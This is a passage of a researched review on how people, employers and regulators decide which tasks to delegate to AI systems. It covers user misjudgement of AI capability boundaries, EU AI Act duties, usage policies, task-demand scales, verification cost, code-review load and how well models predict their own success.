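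As a result, bringing an AI's choices closer to what people want can leave some users worse off. In He and colleagues' model, the loss from a bad choice grows with the square of its distance from the ideal one, so a user who expects the AI's choices to be half as far from her own as they really are expects a quarter of the real loss. Suppose she would lose 5 by delegating and 1 by deciding herself. She expects to lose 1.25 by delegating, so she rightly decides for herself. If a better AI reduces the real loss from delegating to 3, she expects to lose 0.75, so she delegates and loses 3 instead of 1.

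He and colleagues expect self-projection to continue with models after GPT-4o, since users with different tastes can't all be right about what the same system will choose. They are less sure that people will keep misjudging how much AI differs from the average person, because newer models may make choices closer to what people expect.

### Do AI systems still fail at easy tasks?

How much projection matters depends on how often AI systems fail at tasks people find easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and editing or reorganising information. The researchers estimated how hard people would expect each question to be and put it to the models in 15 wordings.

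These models generally got worse as questions became harder for people, unlike ChatGPT in the mathematics experiment. The range of difficulty may explain the difference. The school mathematics problems were multiple-choice and stopped at high-school level, whereas Zhou and colleagues' addition problems involved numbers of up to 100 digits. Over a range that wide, users who expect AI to struggle more with harder questions are right on average.

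She would be wrong to assume that easy questions are safe. Zhou and colleagues found that the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions. Earlier models often failed to answer, so users could at least see that something was wrong. The newer ones were more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

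These results describe models now more than three years old. Even then, stronger models were usually more consistent. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paired easier questions with harder ones. GPT-4 had the highest consistency score, 92.2%, but still failed on some of the easier questions. Zhou and colleagues later published a supplement with dozens of examples of similar problems in 2024 models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe the examples as anecdotal, so the supplement shows that such failures continued but not how common they were.

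Some apparent failures on easy questions came from flaws in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that in most of the older tests it examined, wrong labels and badly written questions caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. After the researchers removed the faulty questions, almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every test.

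More recent studies have found narrower failures. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed the word "loll" 98% of the time, although 83% of people found it. They also missed "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time. Overall, though, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for the models too. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models averaged 100% on adding three small numbers but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, which economists have traditionally considered less demanding for people.

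Similar wording can be as poor a guide as difficulty to whether a model will succeed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, a 2025 paper, compares how often models follow an instruction with how often they follow it reliably across closely similar prompts. For instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, fell from 83% to 40%. A user who saw the smaller model succeed once would have had little reason to expect it to succeed on every similar request.

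The same problem can affect organisations that choose tasks for AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that mark short written answers, finds that agreement between human markers on a question does not reliably predict how well an AI system will mark it. So a school that let AI mark only the questions its teachers agreed on could not be sure that these were the ones the AI marked best.

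Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that developers could consider how hard tasks are for people when training models, so that performance comes closer to what users expect. Developers would need a good measure of that difficulty, and the models themselves don't yet provide one. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of how hard students would find questions correlated at only 0.34 with how hard students actually found them, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44.

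None of these newer studies measured what users believed. It seems no one has published a repeat of Vafa's survey or the mathematics experiments with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how far people's expectations now are from what the systems can do. Failures at easy tasks may be rarer now, but users who see fewer of them also have less reason to expect the next one.

### When easy mistakes made little difference

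If people judge AI as they judge a person, a system that fails at easy tasks should put them off more than one that fails at hard tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found no significant difference between the two cases in how much participants would pay to use the system.

Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork or loop. The researchers controlled whether each participant saw one, three or five errors, and whether those errors occurred on the simplest diagrams or the most complex. To keep people's attention, the researchers paid them 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed.

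Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best under this rule by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who is indifferent to risk and expects to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

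People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The effect of difficulty also did not grow as people saw more errors.

The result does not rule out a small effect. The study was designed to detect differences of about 5 cents, and even two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. Errors on easy diagrams had a significantly worse effect than errors on hard ones on how useful participants said AI was to them (p = 0.036). Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the result fits the idea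 that people judge AI by human standards when they know little about it.

Average bids also can't show whether people learned where the tool failed. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams should have bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones. Two groups could therefore have the same average bid even if only one had learned this. The experiment casts more doubt on the claim that easy mistakes put people off a system altogether than on the claim that people misjudge which tasks it can do.

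### Expected boundaries and clear boundaries

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by separating two properties of a capability boundary: whether it matches what users expected before they tried the system, and whether it is clear, meaning that users are confident they know where it lies. A boundary that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples, but users can also learn an unexpected one through experience or because the pattern of errors is easy to see. In the diagram experiment, all the errors fell at one end of the difficulty range, so the pattern was about equally easy to see whether they fell at the easy end or the hard end.

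They give the calculator as an example of an unhumanlike tool that people understand. It is far better than any person at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, and people use it without hesitation because it does what they expect. People who see a calculator multiply two eight-digit numbers don't conclude that it could also write a letter.

Chatbots make it harder for users to understand what a system can do. A calculator's keys roughly show its functions, while a chatbot answers in the same fluent prose whether or not it is competent. Anthis and colleagues point out that conversation also encourages people to see a system as humanlike, and the comparison between Morgan and the black box suggests that this can lead people to delegate the wrong tasks.

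Anthis and colleagues propose testing which property matters more by making the pattern of errors hard to see. The tool might fail whenever a label contained an unusual character, for example, or fail at random. They expect such errors to reduce people's willingness to use the tool more than errors on easy diagrams did. If they are right, developers could help users by making a system's weaknesses easier to recognise, even if those weaknesses remained unlike a person's. Users would struggle to spot some existing weaknesses without that help. For example, "loll", "data" and "papa" all contain repeated letters, but a user whose chatbot made a mistake on one of these words would have little reason to look for that pattern.

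## The view that developers, employers and regulators should set the limits

If users rarely have enough information to find a system's weak spots, someone with more information could find them and decide which tasks people may give it. Developers can test a system on thousands of cases with known answers, while a user sees far fewer results and often never learns whether they were right. If a system gets 2% of translations wrong, a user who carefully checks 20 has a 67% chance of finding no mistakes. A tester needs about 300 correct translations in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Few users would check that many, but a developer has to do it only once for each version.

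Outsiders can also enforce limits. A developer can make a product refuse a task, an employer can block software from certain files, and a regulator can impose fines. Users, by contrast, may not act on what they know, as the camouflage experiments showed. Outside limits also protect people who have no say in whether AI is used, such as a patient whose clinic lets software read her scan.

None of these parties has all the information it needs to set the limits. The developer knows how the system performs but not how much harm a mistake would do in a particular office, while the employer knows the harm but has seldom tested the system. Regulators may know little about either, but they can require the others to test and disclose. Because the capability boundary depends on the stakes as well as the system, existing rules tend to divide the work of setting limits among the three.

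### Cars and medical devices

An operational design domain is the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a driving system's makers designed it to work. United Nations Regulation No. 157 sets legal limits of this kind for systems that keep a car in its lane. Its original version allowed them to drive only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must recognise when it is about to leave these conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must begin to stop the car.

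If a car checks whether conditions are suitable for its automated driving system, the driver does not need to know the system's limits. Some manufacturers have stated the conditions only in the manual, and drivers have used some of those systems outside them, sometimes with fatal results.

For medical devices, the equivalent is the indications for use, which state what condition a device is meant to diagnose or treat, and in which patients. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its indications cover diabetic patients aged 22 or over who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and specify the camera the clinic must use. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not.

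These indications show the limits of the evidence, which may not be the limits of the device. IDx-DR might work equally well on a 20-year-old. Partly for this reason, US law lets doctors treat their own patients with a legally marketed device for any condition, even outside its indications (off-label use). The manufacturer generally may not promote such uses, and a doctor who chooses one badly can face a malpractice claim. The indications therefore restrict the seller more than the doctor, who has to judge the device's limits when she departs from them.

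### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends this approach to software in many other fields. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider (usually the developer) specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit.

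Article 13 governs what providers must tell deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, the instructions for use must include:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy that deployers can expect, how the provider measured it, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse
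- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its initial assessment
- how long the system should last and what maintenance and software updates it needs

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse the system's output and to stop it. The article does not require anyone to test whether overseers understand the system.

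Article 26 requires deployers, including employers, to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure it suits the intended purpose. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could still create a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. That assessment must describe the intended use and the oversight measures, according to *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

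Under the three articles, the provider finds the system's capability boundary, the deployer keeps the work inside it, and a trained overseer watches for failures. But the provider's accuracy figure is an average over its test cases. If the provider states in the instructions for a recruitment tool that it is 92% accurate, the overseer still has to work out which applicants the tool is likely to misjudge.

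A provider might also try to avoid the duties by describing its system's purpose narrowly. That may not work for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's briefing, explains that such a system can be high-risk because of the realistic ways it could fail, not only because of its stated purpose.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, it is now 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

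### General-purpose models

Unlike a recruitment tool, a chatbot has no specific purpose for its maker to state. Article 25 of the Act partly deals with this by shifting the provider's responsibilities to anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk. A shopkeeper who set up her chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore have to test it and write its instructions, although she knows much less about the model than the company that trained it.

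Developers set limits through usage policies, which customers must accept. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which take effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* both ban uses such as weapons development and fraud outright. They also set conditions on some work where mistakes could do serious harm.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Professional advice | Nobody may build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved | A qualified person must review personal legal, medical or financial recommendations before an individual receives them |
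| Decisions about people | A human must review high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and employment | A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, except for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour |
| Telling people that AI was involved | No general requirement | Required for high-risk advice and decisions |
| Machinery | No separate rule, but the review requirement covers actions that materially affect safety | A qualified person must be able to stop the machine, and limits such as speed or dose must not depend on the model's output |

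Anthropic's policy is more specific about who must review what, but neither developer bases these rules on how well its models do each task. Under Anthropic's rules, a qualified person must check a tax return that an app prepares for a customer, whether the model gets 70% or 99.9% of returns right. An insurer can pay a claim on the model's recommendation without review but needs a review to refuse one, although the model could be equally unreliable at both. This is a sensible way to protect claimants, but it doesn't show which tasks the model does well. Neither policy appears to stop the shopkeeper from asking a chatbot to work out her own shop's sales tax, which her chatbot has already got wrong.

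Lawyers have read OpenAI's rule on professional advice mainly as protection for the company. The October 2025 version banned the "provision" of such advice without a professional involved. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* says that ChatGPT would keep answering legal and medical questions as before, and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* likewise describes developers shifting the burden to users. The 2026 wording applies only to people who build or offer tools for others.

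Anthropic's rule for machinery comes closest to an operational design domain. If a model controls a robot arm, the arm or a separate controller must limit the arm's speed and reach, whatever the model outputs. Engineers can build such a limit because speed is easy to measure, but no sensor measures how close a written request is to the limit of what a model can do well.

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the testing of new models. These contain more measurements than the policies, but they concentrate on dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. They usually report competence as average scores on published tests, and a user can't tell from an average whether the model will succeed at her task.

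### Measuring task demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, is the most developed attempt to make that prediction. Its method scores questions and models on the same scales, so that a tester can compare the abilities a question requires with those a model has. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study that found language models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty.

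Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and a written guide gives examples for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowledge might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

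The researchers first compared GPT-4o's ratings on a sample with a consensus among five people. The two agreed closely, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 published tests, and 15 language models answered them.

A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5% of the school mathematics questions in GSM8K, which typically demand only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It solved 13.3% of the hard olympiad-level problems in OlymMATH, which demand around 4 or 5 on some scales. A company that needs 98% accuracy would have to set its limit well below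 the model's ability, because the model fails about half the questions at that level.

The researchers trained a separate random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, for each model. Each forest uses the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. The researchers tested the forests on questions they had not seen, some from tasks in the training data, some from tasks left out of it and some from whole benchmarks left out.

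The table gives AUROC, the chance that the program rated a random question the model got right as more likely to succeed than a random question it got wrong. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figures for single models come from the preprint of the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

| Questions | Average of 15 models, weighted by accuracy | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
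|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The researchers trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the scales on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. The scales also gave realistic probabilities, with predicted and actual success rates differing on average by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure probably comes from the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which does not measure the share of correct predictions.

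A rough calculation shows how this would affect task scoping. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly. Suppose it does equally well on a new benchmark, and an employer uses the program to decide which of 100 questions from that benchmark to delegate to it. Suppose also that the program's ratings for the questions GPT-4o gets right and those it gets wrong form two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.83, a cut-off midway between the curves sorts about 75% of the questions correctly. The employer then delegates about 60 questions, and GPT-4o gets about 12% of them wrong, compared with 29% of all 100. To bring the error rate under 3%, the employer could delegate only about 15 questions.

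The performance of o1, the strongest model, was harder to predict. The researchers attribute this largely to a shortage of very difficult questions, which left too few failures to learn from. The problem is probably worse for the more capable models released since. The method also covers only text, and the tests include little of the back-and-forth of ordinary chatbot use.

Unlike usage policies, this approach offers a way to judge requests by what they demand instead of by their subject. A program that scored the shopkeeper's delivery round might detect the arithmetic in what looks like a writing task. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers could use such predictions to reject a query, or send it to a better model, before anyone relies on the answer.

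### Blunt rules, workarounds and change

Critics of outside limits object that broad rules forbid useful work. According to its changelog, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts. Its current policy bans spam and impersonation but not these tools in general, so a shopkeeper could now use one to announce a sale.

Exceptions can make a rule less rigid. Anthropic exempts general information, internal drafts and explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given, and OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners. Off-label use is a much wider exception. But wide exceptions leave the decision to individuals, so they work only if those individuals know the system's limits. Most chatbot users lack the training and professional duty that help a doctor make that judgement.

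People can also get around the rules. A worker whose employer blocks a chatbot can open it on her phone. Anthropic's exemption for general information lets an app explain a tax rule without applying it to the customer's situation. The customer may then apply the rule herself and get it wrong. Both developers ban attempts to evade their safeguards and can suspend accounts, but a company can't easily see what a customer does with an answer.

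Supporters of outside limits can reply that a rule can prevent many errors without stopping everyone, and that limits built into a product are harder to avoid than limits in a document. The lane-keeping regulation uses built-in limits. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Limits are much harder to build into a chatbot, because users can reword a request until it looks acceptable.

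Finally, limits go out of date. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026. The company at first reviewed individual applications, which was closer to approving an intended purpose, but in 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval and then stopped requiring them to register. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* applied its high-risk requirements only to output that consumers see, but the current policy also covers employers who use a model to rank applicants. The start date for the AI Act's rules on stand-alone high-risk systems has slipped by 16 months.

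Regulators can allow for some of this by approving changes in advance. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan for future modifications, and Article 13 requires providers to list their planned changes. Developers can also retest each version, which is easier with smaller tests. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from a much smaller set of questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses their scales to select small test sets. The scales are meant to stay fixed as models improve, but they also need extending. The preprint proposes a second guide for questions above level 5.

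If an update makes a system worse at a permitted task, people who follow the rules will let errors through. Whoever sets the limit is better placed than a user to catch such a change, but only if they test the system again after every update.

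## The view that checks and the system's own confidence can replace knowledge of its limits

Finding a system's limits takes a lot of testing, and an update can make the results obsolete. Two proposals are meant to avoid most of that work. One is to choose tasks by how easily someone can check the result, so that the system's chance of getting it right matters less. The other is to have the system report how likely it is to fail at the current task.

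### Verification cost and reversibility

Verification cost is the time, money or effort it takes to find out whether a result is right. Suppose a task costs a user d to do herself and v to check, and the system succeeds with probability p. If she delegates, she always pays for the check, and when it reveals a failure she also pays to do the task. Her expected cost is v + (1 − p)d, which is lower than d whenever:

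p > v/d

If a letter takes 20 minutes to write and 2 to check, delegating saves time as long as the system gets more than one letter in ten right, so the user needs to know almost nothing about the system. If checking takes 18 minutes, the system has to get more than nine in ten right, and the user needs a good idea of its limits.

This assumes that she catches every error, but a less thorough check can also work. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a user who delegated everything could expect 16.4 errors. If she checked all the results and corrected 82% of the errors, fewer than three would remain. To get the error rate below 3% by sorting tasks, she had to sort about 95% of them correctly. But people differ a lot in how well they check. The best Stall Catchers players caught nearly 82% of the assistant's errors, while at the weakest players' rate more than ten errors would remain.

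*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, includes verifiability and reversibility among eleven characteristics that should affect whether and how to delegate a task. Mathematical proofs and formally verified code are highly verifiable, so people can delegate them to a system they don't trust and let a program check the result. Open-ended research is very hard to verify. Reversibility is how far someone can undo a task's effects, which is possible after drafting an email but not after sending one.

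An AI-drafted reply to a customer who asks about opening hours passes both tests, because the shopkeeper knows the hours, can read the draft in seconds and can delete it if it is wrong. Letting an AI agent negotiate with a foreign supplier and confirm the order fails both, because she can't read the correspondence without paying a translator and she owes the money once the agent has confirmed the order.

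Some tasks are easy to check or easy to undo, but not both. A user could easily check whether an agent had removed the right duplicates from her customer list, but without a backup she would find any mistake too late to restore the deleted records. She can amend a wrong tax return, but she may not discover the error for years.

To make more tasks pass, Tomašev and colleagues suggest what they call contract-first decomposition. A task goes ahead only if its outcome can be verified precisely. Otherwise, the person or system delegating it splits it into smaller pieces until each one can be verified by an available check, such as an automated test. The shopkeeper could have the agent stop before confirming the order and show her the quantity, price and delivery date on the supplier's own order form.

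Splitting a task does not always help, because every piece can be correct when the whole is not. Someone could check every citation in a research report and not realise that it left out the most important study. Splitting a task sensibly also takes some understanding of the work. Checking adds expense too, and Tomašev and colleagues note that for some high-stakes tasks, close monitoring could make an AI system more expensive than a person.

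### Checking as a skill

The time or money needed to check a system's work depends on who checks it. A lawyer who needs two hours to write a lease might check a draft in 20 minutes, so delegating saves her time if the system gets more than one lease in six right. The shopkeeper wanted the system because she lacks a lawyer's skill, but checking a lease takes the same skill, so she has to pay somebody who has it. If a lawyer charges $400 to write a lease and $300 to check one, she saves money only if the system is right more than three times in four.

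Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A person who can't solve a difficult sudoku can still tell whether a completed grid is right. In everyday work, though, checking often means doing much of the original task. To check a summary of a contract, somebody has to read the contract, and to check a sales tax total, somebody has to know which goods are exempt. Automated software tests can take little effort to run, but they only catch the kinds of fault their writers thought of.

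### Review capacity in a software company

Programming should suit this approach well, because programmers can run code, test it automatically and often undo a change. They also submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to those reviews at a mid-sized software company. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal after ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

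Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

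People reviewed more changes than before, but if the earlier shares held in early 2025, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the additional human review was also cursory. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

It is unclear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He, Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Automated review may have caught many faults that people would have caught. But an AI reviewer also has a capability boundary, so a company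 that relies on the reviewer needs to know what kinds of fault it misses.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, but they did not go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

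### Reviews in open-source projects

Human review is also patchy in open-source software, where anyone can see the code and often propose changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests AI agents had written in popular projects. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the share that no human checked is probably lower.

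*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the agents can't be the only cause of the shortfall.

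The contributors who know the code least may also get the least scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that, among changes written with AI, projects approved those from contributors with little or no ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the reverse for changes written without AI.

Having AI review the code does not seem to solve the problem. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the volume. Of those surveyed, 89% said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they were reviewing were valid, so automated reviews gave them something else to check.

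### Calibration and discrimination

People who can't check every result would benefit from knowing which ones are most likely to be wrong. They could use the system's own confidence to identify these, if that confidence has both good calibration and good discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of success, so a well-calibrated system succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is how well the system's confidence separates successes from failures.

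A common measure of calibration groups the tasks by stated confidence and takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each group:

Σ (n/N) |confidence − success rate|

Here n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. AUROC, used earlier for predictions from task demands, also measures discrimination. Ties between a success and a failure count as half.

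Suppose three systems each attempt ten tasks and succeed on six, and a user delegates a task only if the stated chance of success is above 70%.

| | Stated chance of success | Calibration error | AUROC | Tasks delegated | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| System B | 95% for the six successes, 85% for the four failures | 0.37 | 1.00 | 10 | 4 |
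| System C | 80% for five tasks (four successes), 40% for the other five (two successes) | 0 | 0.71 | 5 | 1 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her choose between tasks. System B is badly overconfident, yet it would be the most useful of the three if she learned to delegate only when its confidence is above 90%. She would then have to learn a single cut-off instead of a whole capability boundary, but that is still something she has to learn about the system.

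A confidence score also lets the system abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or passes the case to a person when its confidence is low.

### Predicting success before an attempt

To choose tasks, a user needs to know before the system starts how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had the models attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do.

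More capable models were not generally better at this. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but the OpenAI and Meta models showed no such trend. The results may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to prevent them from solving the task before giving an estimate.

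A second experiment tested whether experience would help. Each model received offers of nine programming contracts, one at a time, and learned the result after each attempt. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that the model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

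Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing. Models that improved their profits did so mainly by taking fewer contracts, rather than by getting much better at telling good ones from bad. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, which suggests that the main problem was overconfidence in those estimates.

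A user might instead ask an agent how the work is going and stop it if it seems likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 longer programming tasks, asking for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning was turned on this time, but the models that used it did no better than the others.

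### Whole jobs and individual answers

An employer may want to know whether a system suits a whole job before having any correct answers to test it against. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied this with 316 tasks from 31 datasets. In each task, a language model received one row of a table at a time and predicted a missing value, such as whether a patient had diabetes or whether a flight would be late.

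They described the 31 main tasks to four models and asked each to rate its skill. For the three smaller models, the ratings had little or no relation to actual performance. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat informative, but for all four models, how widely the predictions varied from row to row was a better guide. If a model gives almost every patient the same risk of diabetes, it probably can't tell the patients apart. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between tasks for GPT-4o and 27% for the small Llama model.

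The study also gives a reason to doubt that users can choose tasks by subject. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's performance was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. An employer who found that the model predicted one fact about patients well would have had little reason to trust it to predict another. Part of the variation within datasets arose because some facts are hard for any method to predict. After the researchers adjusted for this, the share between datasets rose to 53%.

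The models were poorly calibrated on individual answers, often giving risks that were consistently too high or too low. Their predictions could still help decide when to abstain, because those closer to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate. An employer could accept those and send the rest to a person. This method's success varied greatly across tasks, with AUROC between about 0.4 and 0.9, and was highest on tasks the model already did well. An employer who relied on it would therefore get the least protection on the tasks where the model was weakest.

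### When experts judge better than the system

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements of their own reliability with human experts' judgements of theirs. They used 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all published after March 2025 so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Fifteen models and a group of scientists predicted the results. The scientists, three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own specialities.

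The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, compared with about 20% for the scientists. Both groups rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The scientists' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave.

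The models were also more accurate on questions that the scientists had rated as more feasible. So some questions were easier for the models to predict than others, but the models' own ratings did not reflect this. A laboratory could have used the scientists' ratings to decide which of a model's predictions to take seriously.

That would still leave most of the questions unanswered. If the scientists were right 20% of the time overall and at least 5% of the time at every rating, at most about a fifth of the questions can have been in the category where they were right 80% of the time. A specialist would also have to look at every question, and part of the reason for using a model was to save specialists' time.

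The newest models in these three studies, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. The more capable models released since may judge their own abilities better. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly, and the trend among the Claude models on short tasks suggests that it can. The other two families show no similar trend, so greater ability may not guarantee better calibration.

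### How confidence reaches the user

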